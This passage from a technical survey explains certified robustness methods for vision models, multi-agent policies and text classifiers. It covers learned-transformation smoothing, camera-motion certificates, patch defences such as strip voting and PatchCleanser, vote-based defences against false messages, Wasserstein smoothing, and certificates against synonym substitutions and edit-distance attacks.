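*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) addresses transformations such as defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, which have no known convenient rule for combining two of them. It trains a second network to imitate the transformation. This network encodes the parameter θ as F₁(θ) and the image x as F₂(x), adds the two codes, and decodes the sum into an image with H.

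Adding the codes makes the transformation behave almost like a shift in the code space. GSmooth adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameter and noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the code. If F₁ is linear, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p)/M, where M is the largest value of

√(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²)

over the permitted parameters. Here d measures how far the transformation departs from a pure shift in the code space. If d is zero, the radius is σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), as for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the radius is 29% smaller.

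On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 25.0% of images against defocus blur, 44.6% against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation. The methods it was compared with could not certify against any of these. An attack using defocus blur on the same model left only 25.5% of images correctly classified, so a tighter proof could barely raise the defocus figure. For rotations of up to 10°, GSmooth certified 65.6%, somewhat less than TSS.

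These certificates apply to the imitation, and a second theorem transfers them to the real transformation. If the imitation's L_2 error is always below ε, the certified radius for the real transformation is at least 1 − Aε times the radius for the imitation, where A depends on the imitating network. The theorem requires a bound on the error for every permitted parameter value, and measuring the error on samples would only estimate that bound. Similarly, using a search to find the maximum in M would only estimate it. Safety-critical use requires proven bounds on both quantities.

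### Camera motion in three dimensions

Rotating a flat image imitates a camera that rolls around its viewing direction. If the camera turns sideways or up and down without changing position, a formula called a homography gives the new picture, except for whatever enters at the edges, without needing distances. A change of position is harder to model because near objects move further in the picture than distant ones. With a 60° field of view and an image 84 pixels wide, moving the camera 1 cm sideways shifts an object half a metre away by about 1.5 pixels and one five metres away by about 0.15. One photograph doesn't contain these distances or show what will appear from behind an object.

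Hu, Liu and colleagues developed two smoothing methods for camera motion. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) adds noise to the camera's position or angle, and *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) adds it to the pixels. Both methods must compute what the camera would see from a slightly different pose, and the group's MetaRoom dataset makes this possible for indoor objects. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the dataset contains dense clouds of measured points, which a program projects onto the image plane of a camera in any nearby pose.

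Noise on the camera's pose gives a radius directly in centimetres or degrees, but every random sample needs a newly rendered picture. One certificate would take 100,000 renderings at the sample count TSS uses for brightness. The network's vote also needs pictures from random poses around the current one, so a robot would have to carry a model of the scene or physically move its camera. With pixel noise, the vote needs only noisy copies of the one picture the robot already has. Only the certification needs rendered pictures, at poses close enough together to bound how much the picture changes between them, as TSS does for angles. This is manageable for motion along one axis, but a camera can move and turn in six independent ways, and 20 values for each would make 64 million poses.

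Deterministic verifiers have started to cover camera motion too, on a very small scale or for flat scenes. The MetaRoom test in the 2025 edition of an annual competition for verification programs used images of 32 by 56 pixels and camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. With a 60° field of view, that rotation shifts the image by about 0.0002 of a pixel. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula for each pixel value in terms of the camera's pose, then fits linear bounds that an ordinary verifier can use to check the network. A homography also describes how a flat surface looks from different positions, so the method suits the paper's example, a network that recognises runways. The paper reports that this network and others from the verification competition are vulnerable to camera motion, and it describes robustness to such motion as an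 open problem.

### Tests on a robot policy

None of these papers applies parameter smoothing to a policy or controller. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result for camera motion, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. Its policy learned from demonstrations to put a bowl in a drawer in simulation. The guarantee concerns how far the policy's commanded movements could change if its fixed camera turned by up to 1° around each axis and moved by up to 1 mm in each direction.

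Bounds propagated through the whole image network would have been too loose, so Huang and colleagues froze that network, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and trained only the small network behind it, penalising the range of actions that bound propagation allowed. They then drew one random camera pose for each of 200 starting situations and recorded the largest change in the policy's continuous actions over 16 states per situation. For a new situation with a new random pose, the largest change will be no greater than the second-largest of these 200 values with probability at least 99%.

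The median limit over three training runs was 0.111 in the policy's action units, against 0.191 for ordinary training, and the trained policies still succeeded in at least 85% of attempts. In smoothing, the randomness is part of the model, and the certificate covers the worst change within the radius. Here the camera's error is random, so the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the pose or to a camera that drifts mostly in one direction. The test also compared actions in fixed states, so it doesn't bound how far the robot would stray as its altered actions accumulate.

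## What can be guaranteed when an attacker fully controls part of the input?

Someone who puts a sticker in a camera's view can show any pattern in one part of the image but can't change the rest. Certified defences for this case assume a limit on how much of the image the attacker can change, but no limit on how much each pixel can change. They run the network on many different parts of the image, so that the attacker can influence only a known number of its answers, and the proof consists mostly of counting those answers. A similar defence protects an agent that receives messages from several senders, where the counting gives a lower bound on the agent's return.

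In a patch attack, the attacker chooses where to place a region of limited size and sets its pixels to any values. In a sparse attack, the attacker sets any ρ pixels, which need not be neighbours, to any values. In an attack on sensors or messages, the attacker controls everything that a limited number of sources send. All three attacks are limited in their L_0 count, the number of coordinates that differ from the original input. Many papers call this count a norm, but it isn't one, because doubling a change would double any norm and doesn't affect the count.

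A certificate for any 25 altered pixels also covers a 5 by 5 patch, but it proves far more than a patch defence needs. A 32 by 32 image has 784 possible positions for the patch and about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 pixels.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites an attack that reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero with a patch covering about 2% of the pixels. The best uncertified defence of the time kept only 14% accuracy against an attack that Chiang and colleagues designed to defeat it.

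### Votes from strips of the image

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches in the same 2020 paper. They used interval bound propagation, with bounds that have to cover every value from black to white for each pixel under the patch. For 5 by 5 pixel patches on CIFAR-10, they certified 30.3% of images, and accuracy on unattacked images was only 47.8%. They considered the method unlikely to work on ImageNet.

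Levine and Feizi's method, derandomised smoothing, shows the network only a small part of the image at a time. If that part doesn't overlap the patch, the attacker can't affect the network's answer for that part. A block of adjacent pixels is less likely to overlap the patch than the same number of pixels chosen at random. On an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include an attacked pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of the time.

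Vertical strips gave the best results. For an image 32 pixels wide and strips 4 pixels wide, the method works as follows.

1. The network classifies 32 versions of the image, one for each column at which a strip can start. It sees only the strip, which wraps round at the edge, and a special "no data" value everywhere else.
2. Each version votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it may also vote for none. The class with the most votes wins.
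3. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, each of these takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16.

A lead of more than 16 votes therefore certifies the class. If every strip votes once and only two classes receive votes, the winning class needs at least 25 of the 32 votes to be certified.

The network can classify all 32 versions, so the certificate has no failure probability. Levine and Feizi's earlier defence against sparse attacks, which classifies images from randomly chosen pixels, needs between 10,000 and 100,000 samples per image. On CIFAR-10, using every strip instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy on validation images from 50.4% to 57.4%. The voting threshold, which lets the network abstain on a strip, made little difference on CIFAR-10 but raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53% on MNIST,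 where many strips are completely black.

The count does not depend on the patch's height, so the certificate covers any change within five neighbouring columns. This includes moving the vertical white line of the earlier example by up to four pixels. It also includes erasing the line, so the certificate has the same drawback as one for an L_p ball.

### Hiding the patch with masks

Giving a network only a strip of an image withholds most of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best earlier certified defences had an accuracy of about 55% on unattacked ImageNet images. Its own method hides a small region and gives the network the rest, and it works with any image classifier.

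For every possible position of the patch, at least one mask must hide it completely. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover a patch p pixels wide. A 32 × 32 pixel patch takes up about 2% of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. With masks 64 pixels wide, six positions in each direction are enough to cover it, giving 36 masks that each hide about 8% of the image.

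The defended classifier then decides in up to two rounds.

1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that class.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting answers agree, it returns that class.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

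To certify a clean test image, the program places every pair of masks on it and checks that the network always gives the correct class. The proof needs only one mask, M, that hides the patch completely. With M placed on both, the attacked and clean images are identical.

- The first round can't agree on a wrong class, because the answer under M is correct.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because adding M as the second mask gives the correct class.
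- If the most common answer is wrong, M's answer is in the minority. It passes the second round, because the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, so the classifier never falls back on the wrong majority.

Xiang and colleagues compared the methods in one set of tests, and their figures for the older defences differ slightly from those above. A 5 by 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

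| Defence | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: ordinary and certified accuracy | ImageNet, 2% patch: ordinary and certified accuracy | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Chiang and colleagues) | 47.8%, 30.8% | – | – |
| Strips (Levine and Feizi) | 83.9%, 56.2% | 44.4%, 14.0% | 4.74 s |
| 36 masks (Xiang and colleagues) | 98.7%, 89.1% | 83.9%, 62.1% | 0.67 s |
| Fewer masks (Xiang and colleagues) | – | 82.7%, 44.3% | 0.08 s |

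Some of the improvement comes from a better network, since the rows for masks use a vision transformer, a more recent design than the small networks of the earlier papers. With an older convolutional network, 36 masks still certified 53.0% on ImageNet, compared with 14.0% for strips.

An attacker who can't change the answer may still delay it. If the first-round predictions all agree, the defence needs 36 runs of the network, but a second round can bring the total to almost 1,300. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant whose worst-case number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower ordinary accuracy.

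The guarantee also depends on knowing the patch's maximum size and shape in advance, a requirement that *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls impractical. The proof does not hold if the patch is larger than expected. A defence can cover more kinds of patch, but its certified accuracy falls. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the pixels and 49.8% for any rectangle of up to that area. For two square patches of 1% each it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

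*PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the two rounds of masks to features inside the network instead of to the image, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends them to classifiers that assign several labels to an image.

### Recovering the answer or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser certifies recovery, which means that an attacked image still receives the correct class. Minority Reports, an older masking defence, certifies only detection, which means that an attacked image receives either the correct class or an alarm. One round of masks is enough for detection. If the network classifies the clean image correctly under each single mask, it also classifies every attacked version correctly under at least one mask, so its predictions can't all be the same wrong class.

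Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports, which detects patch attacks, with PatchCleanser, which recovers the correct label, using the same masks for both. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified detection for up to 74.3% of images. When they tuned it to about 84% accuracy on clean images, similar to PatchCleanser's, it certified detection for only about 60%, no better than PatchCleanser's certified recovery rate. An attacker can also trigger the alarm at will, so detection alone is a poor fit for an agent that must act at every step.

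Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim to certify recovery with a single round of masking. Their masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, the classifier returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class. They report certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet and 96.4% for a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, both well above PatchCleanser's.

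The paper's theorems prove the coverage but not that the vote returns the correct class, and coverage alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are 12 masks and k = 2, and the two masks that hide the patch both give "stop sign". If the patch changes nine of the other ten answers to "speed limit" and leaves one at "stop sign", no class has exactly two votes, and the rule returns "speed limit".

Until a proof excludes such cases, the published percentages have not been shown to hold for certified recovery. They may hold for detection if they come from checking each single mask, and the 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports. Two of the paper's ImageNet results are also hard to reconcile, because certified accuracy falls to 62% with masks 120 pixels wide but is still about 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide, which need larger masks.

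The gain in speed is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues use one round where PatchCleanser may need two, but their formula gives 1,176 masks for the 2% patch, which is close to PatchCleanser's worst case with 36 masks. Their paper reports no running times.

All these accuracies were measured on clean test images. If an image already contains a patch, a certificate computed from it using strips or pairs of masks also covers the clean original, as with L_p balls, because the two images differ only within that patch. But a patch that changes the network's answers usually makes the check fail, because some masks leave it visible. *MRCert* (2026) proposes certificates for images that contain a patch, using conditions that involve up to four masks at once.

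### Votes over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies voting to reinforcement learning. Several agents share what they observe, and at every step the attacker can replace up to C of the messages that one agent receives with any content. C must be less than half the number of messages. The agent doesn't know which messages are false, but its own observations remain correct.

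During training, which involves no attacker, the agent's policy receives the agent's own observations and a random subset of the messages. Once deployed, the agent runs this policy on every subset of the same size. It then takes the action proposed most often if it has a fixed list of actions, or the median of each coordinate if its actions are continuous.

Eight messages form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one false one. Because honest pairs are the majority, each coordinate of the median lies between the lowest and highest values computed from honest pairs. When actions come from a fixed list, a winner with at least 14 votes must have at least one vote from an honest pair. The agent can check at each step whether the winner has at least 14 votes.

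The table shows how many subsets are free of false messages when the agent receives eight messages. The guarantee for the median requires more than half of the subsets to be free of them.

| Messages per subset | 1 false message | 2 false messages | 3 false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 21 of 28 | 15 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| 3 | 35 of 56 | 20 of 56 | 10 of 56 |

Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages but give the policy less information for each proposal. The vote can also suppress rare information. If only one sender has noticed an obstacle, its message appears in just 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote them. The method therefore works best when honest messages overlap in content.

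Sun and colleagues certify only that some honest pair would have chosen the action, not that the action stays the same under attack. By the count used for strips, 13 affected votes can reduce a lead by 26, so certifying an unchanged action would require practically all 28 pairs to agree before the attack. The certified action can still be bad, because the honest pair that chose it may be wrong. If one honest pair proposes a bad action and the attacker adds all 13 affected votes, that action has 14 votes, which is enough to win unless the other 14 pairs all agree.

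The median has a different weakness, which is that an action between two safe actions may itself be unsafe. Sun and colleagues give the example of honest messages that suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, where 45 is also safe. But if some honest pairs suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median action may be to drive straight into it.

### From single actions to the return

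For a fixed list of actions, the vote also gives a lower bound on the return. If the winning action has at least 14 votes at every step, some honest pair would also have produced each action taken. The same episode could then have happened without an attack if the policy had drawn those pairs. The return under attack is therefore at least the lowest return the policy could get from honest messages, over all sequences of pairs. Unlike the earlier lower bounds on the return, this one holds without a limit on the size of the changes or their total over the episode.

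That lowest return is hard to find. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it from runs without an attacker, but such runs can miss the worst case. If one of the 28 pairs proposes a bad action at each step, random draws will select that pair ten times in a row about once in 300 trillion attempts. An attacker may be able to force those ten selections, so the lowest return seen in ordinary runs is not a sound bound.

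For continuous actions, the attack can lower the expected discounted return by at most

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the range that honest subsets propose, and ε_P is the largest total difference in the probabilities of the next state. V_max is the largest possible size of the expected discounted return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V_max can be 100. Even when ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the bound then allows a loss of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

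The method performed much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell one another where they have seen it. In InventoryManager, ten distributors share information about demand and decide how much to restock. Sun and colleagues used pairs of messages in both tasks and compared their method with ordinary training and with adversarial training against two attackers. The attacks included random messages in FoodCollector, rearranged demand figures in InventoryManager, and, in both tasks, messages from an attacker that had learned to minimise the agent's reward.

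With one or two false messages, the voting agent's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. The other agents' rewards fell sharply, and under the learned attacks they sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. With three false messages the guarantee no longer applies, but the voting agent still did better than the ordinary one. In FoodCollector it also did much better than the ordinary agent when it used a single random pair of messages at each step, even though with two false messages both messages in such a pair are true only 54% of the time. These results are averages over five training runs.

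### Sensors and camera patches

Sun and colleagues note that the same voting can be used with other untrusted sources. If one sensor is faulty, at least three are needed for most of the single readings to be correct. Each sensor must also provide enough information to choose an action without the others, which is often not the case with a camera and a touch sensor, for example.

For an agent that sees several frames at once, the number of strip votes a patch can affect depends on whether the patch moves between frames. If the image is 84 pixels wide, the strips 4 and the patch 5, a sticker that stays in the same place on the lens affects 8 of the 84 votes, and a lead of more than 16 votes certifies the action. A patch on a moving object that appears in a different place in each of four frames can affect 32 votes, so the lead must be more than 64.

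A more basic limit of masking is that the masks, or the patch itself, can hide information the agent needs. On an 84 by 84 image, a patch of 12 by 12 pixels covers about 2% of the area, and 36 masks of 24 by 24 pixels satisfy the coverage condition. In Pong, one of these masks always hides the ball completely, so the masked answers can't all be right when the correct move depends on the ball's position. Combining the answers differently wouldn't solve this, because the patch can also cover the ball. The agent then has to find the ball's position from earlier frames where the patch didn't cover it, or from another sensor.

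## What if the perturbation moves intensity between pixels or replaces words?

Moving brightness to a neighbouring pixel and swapping a word for a synonym are small changes that L_p norms measure badly. Certificates exist for both, but the image certificates only cover movements far too small to see. The text certificates cover enormous numbers of rewordings, though they apply to classifiers, and mostly to small networks.

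### The cost of moving intensity

The Wasserstein distance between two images measures how much intensity must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Both images are first scaled so that their pixel values add up to 1. The distance is then the smallest sum of Π_ij · C_ij over all plans that turn the first image into the second, where Π_ij is the intensity moved from pixel i to pixel j and C_ij is the distance between those pixels.

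In the earlier example, each of the white line's 84 pixels holds 1/84 of the intensity. Moving the line by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 84 × 1/84 × 1 = 1, and moving it by 40 pixels gives 40, while the L_2 distance is about 13 in both cases. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an L_2 distance of only 8.4. But if the line is in the middle of the image, the Wasserstein distance is about 19, because 89% of the scaled intensity is now spread over the whole image. The one-pixel shift is therefore larger than this brightening in L_2 distance but much smaller in Wasserstein distance.

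A Wasserstein ball, which contains all images within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original, also includes images that no camera movement produces. A ball of radius 1 includes the image with the whole line shifted by one pixel, and also the image with a tenth of the line's intensity moved by ten pixels.

This perturbation set comes from an attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), which adapted PGD to it. Projecting an image back into a Wasserstein ball is itself an optimisation problem, so the attack solves it approximately and moves intensity only within a 5 by 5 pixel neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.1, enough to move 10% of the intensity by one pixel, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed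 images to 80.7%.

The 76% may be too optimistic. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximate method leaves images well within the allowed distance from the original, which makes the attack substantially weaker than it could be.

Interval bounds cannot provide a proof to replace such tests. Moving one white pixel's intensity to its neighbour is a perturbation of size only 1/84, or about 0.012, so at that radius any single pixel of the line can turn black. Because interval bounds treat each pixel separately, they allow all 84 to turn black at once. Wong and colleagues concluded that certificates would need fundamentally new techniques.

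This problem should affect linear bounds less. If distance counts horizontal and vertical steps between pixels, a linear function of the pixels can fall by at most ε times the largest difference between neighbouring pixels' coefficients over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. A method like CROWN could use this limit in place of the L_q norm, although the limit is loose when coefficients change sharply from one pixel to the next. The paper on the attack doesn't test such a certificate.

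### Noise on the flows between pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certificate for this set. They describe a change to an image by its flows, which are the amounts of intensity that move between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Shifting the white line by one pixel takes 84 flows of 1/84 each, and shifting it by 40 pixels takes 40 times as many. The Wasserstein distance, measured in horizontal and vertical steps, is the smallest sum of absolute flows that produces the change.

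This turns a Wasserstein ball of images into an L_1 ball of flows. Flows also add up, because applying one set and then another has the same effect as applying their sum. The smoothed classifier can therefore add random noise to every flow, take a vote, and use an existing L_1 certificate. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If its standard deviation is σ and the top class has probability at least p, the certified radius, with distance now measured in a straight line, is

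(σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this is about 0.011.

Noise on the flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels does less harm than noise on the pixels themselves, because intensity lost by one pixel is gained by its neighbour. In a square of k by k pixels, independent pixel noise changes the total brightness with variance k²σ². Flow noise changes the total only through flows that cross the square's edge, so the variance is 4kσ². For a 10 by 10 square, the variance is 100σ² with pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise.

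The table shows the largest radius that Levine and Feizi certified for at least half of the test images, and the accuracy of the smoothed model.

| Data | Noise | Ordinary accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | On pixels, σ = 0.005 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| MNIST | On flows, σ = 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | On flows, σ = 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |

These radii are tiny. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is a perturbation of size 1 if nothing leaves the frame, about 76 times the MNIST radius of 0.0132. On the image of the white line, the MNIST radius covers little more than one white pixel moving one place. The CIFAR-10 radius covers less than the intensity of one average pixel moving to its neighbour, and the attack at radius 0.1 was about 450 times that size. On MNIST, the smoothed model withstood the attack up to a median radius about 100 times the certified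 one, so either the certified bound is loose or the attack is weak.

Wasserstein distance also applies to a sensor's readings over time, where intensity moves between moments instead of pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tried flow smoothing on such data and found that it had limited success and gave no reasonable defence against perturbations of about 0.06.

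When an object moves in an agent's observation, the Wasserstein distance between the original and changed images depends on how bright the object is. If the ball in Pong holds 1% of the image's intensity, moving it by 7 pixels, as in CARRL's test, gives a distance of 0.07. That is still five times the MNIST radius, and a certificate that large would have to cover every other rearrangement at the same distance.

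### A shift in the whole data distribution

The same distance can also compare two collections of images. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) match each original image with an altered version and limit the average change in a transformation parameter, such as the strength of the red channel, to ε. The correct labels stay the same.

Their model alters each input once at random and classifies the result. If the random parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its accuracy on the shifted data is at least its accuracy on the original data minus

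erf(ε/(2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. When ε is half of σ, the loss is at most 20 percentage points, so a model with 90% accuracy keeps at least 70%.

This guarantees accuracy on average but not for any single prediction. An average change of ε allows a change of 10ε in a tenth of the images and none in the rest, and the model may misclassify that whole tenth. For a driving agent, such a certificate could bound the share of wrong decisions on a fixed collection of road images, but it would not show that the decision at a particular crossing is right.

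In return, the certificate is quick to compute. With 100,000 samples, it took about 25 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 distribution at 99.9% confidence. Some shifts do not reduce accuracy at all. When the random alteration keeps only one of the three colour channels, a change in colour balance has no effect after rescaling, and the model had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

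### Synonyms and typing errors

A sentence has a finite number of rewordings if each word has a fixed list of substitutes. Suppose a robot receives the instruction "Gently place the small cup on the shelf", in which three words can be replaced.

- "Gently" can become "carefully" or "softly".
- "Place" can become "put", "set" or "lay".
- "Small" can become "little".

If each original word counts as one of the options, the sentence has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 versions. Seven of them have at most one replacement, and 18 have at most two. A program can check all 24 by running the network on each. But *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions for IMDB film reviews, a standard test of classifying text as positive or negative.

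Jia and colleagues use interval bounds to cover every version of the text that the permitted word replacements can produce. A network represents each word as a vector, so they take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the permitted words. These ranges form a box around the word vectors, and interval bound propagation then carries the box through the network as it does for images. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, which loosens the bounds, so they train an extra layer that rearranges the vectors to fit synonyms into a smaller box.

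Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB when every replaceable word could be changed. An attack that searched for damaging replacements left 75.0% of reviews correctly classified, so the certified accuracy could not have been much higher. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

If an attacker can change only a few symbols, a box around all the synonyms is larger than necessary. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) start with the original sentence and every version with exactly one replacement, which makes seven points in the robot example. To allow up to δ replacements, they move each of the other points δ times as far from the original. The region between these points contains every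 sentence with up to δ replacements. They compute the first layer's output at each point, take the smallest and largest values, and propagate intervals from there.

They tested this on short extracts from film reviews, with up to three words replaced by synonyms or up to three typing errors, where an error replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Each extract had few enough altered versions to check them all, although one sentence had 1.4 million.

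| Permitted changes | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when every version is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| 3 typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| 3 typing errors | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
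| 3 synonyms | Interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Against typing errors, adversarial training achieved 74.9% accuracy under attack, slightly better than training with interval bounds, but only 25.8% when every allowed error was checked. The attack had missed most of the damaging errors. One such error changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which flipped the model's prediction from negative to positive.

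Both papers used small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a much deeper pretrained language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions.

### Voting over shortened texts

Lists of substitutes don't cover inserted or deleted words. Edit distance covers both, along with replacements, by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies against all three by deleting symbols at random and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened sequences.

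Suppose an attacker replaces r symbols, and the model deletes each symbol with probability q. With probability q^r, all the attacker's symbols disappear, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore take at most 1 − q^r from the winning class's probability. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that this limit also holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. If the winning class has probability at least p, it keeps its majority for every r up to

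ln(1.5 − p)/ln q, rounded down.

With q = 0.995 and p = 0.99, this is 134 edits.

The test task was to detect malicious programs from their bytes. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and certified accuracy was 91% at 128 edited bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Each certificate took on the order of 1,000 runs of the network, whereas checking every edited file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. On a second collection of files, accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, even at a lower deletion rate of 99%.

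The method suits long files, where the remaining 0.5% can still contain enough evidence, but a short instruction has too few words to spare. For the robot's eight-word sentence, the probability that every word disappears is q⁸. Even if the model were right whenever at least one word remained, its guaranteed probability after two edits would be q² − q⁸, which is at most about 47%. Two edits are therefore impossible to certify unless the correct action is the one the model chooses for an empty instruction.

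### Same wording, different meaning

Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a certificate for one replaced word would require the same answer for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. Deleting "not" from a robot's instruction "Do not open the valve" is also a single edit, but it reverses the instruction. A model that handles these cases correctly cannot have such a certificate, as with the L_p ball that contained the blank image. Certificates for a few changed letters have the same problem when a typing error produces another valid word, such as "cap" instead of "cup".

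Synonym lists avoid the worst of this, but only to the extent that the lists are accurate. Jia and colleagues built theirs automatically from words with similar vectors, then used a language model to remove replacements that made a sentence implausible. They found that following links from synonym to synonym connected 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so they allow only one step from the original word. Their certificate doesn't cover paraphrases that change the word order.

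Each word's list contains at most its eight nearest words, so "put" may be on the list for "place" while "place" is missing from the list for "put". A certificate for the received sentence may therefore not cover the sentence the user wrote. Edit distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate for the received text covers the original whenever the attacker stayed within the certified distance.

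None of these papers tests a model that writes text or an agent that follows instructions. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful guarantees for models that produce sentences, such as machine translation systems. Random deletion doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it could in principle be used with a large language model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. But at 1,000 runs per decision it would be slow and expensive, and it would still fail on short instructions.

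Unlike a camera image, an instruction normally stays the same for the whole episode, which makes it easier to check every version. If the simulator and the policy are deterministic, 24 simulated episodes from a given starting state, one for each version of the robot's sentence, give the exact worst return over the set. If an attacker could reword the instruction at every step, there would be about 63 trillion combinations after ten steps.

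## Can the set of perturbations be learned from data?

No formula or list of substitutes describes how rain, worn road paint or a low sun changes an image, but a generative model can learn these changes from photographs and apply them to new images. A certificate can then cover every image that the model produces within stated limits. Its value depends on whether the model can produce the images that a camera will record in use.

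### A ball of codes instead of a ball of pixels

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn from pairs that each consist of an image and an altered version of it. Their generator g takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z, known as a latent code, and returns an altered image. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

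an L_2 ball of codes turned into a set of images. The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks.

- The encoder sees both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution over codes that could describe the difference.
- The prior network sees only the original and returns a normal distribution over the codes to expect.
- The decoder turns a code and the original into an altered image. This is g.

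The training loss penalises errors in the decoder's reconstruction of the altered image and any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The second penalty moves the codes of real changes towards the region where the prior has most of its probability. Wong and Kolter rescale the codes so that the prior is a standard normal distribution, then take the ball around its centre.

For a fixed original image, the classifier's output depends only on the code. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method can therefore be applied with Gaussian noise added to the code instead of the pixels, and an L_2 radius for the code gives a guarantee for all the images in S(x).

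That radius has to be large. For corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, balls of radius 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images. If the noise has σ = 1, like the prior, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 3.8, which covers only about half of the corrupted images. More noise raises this limit, but the decoder then receives codes unlike those it was trained on.

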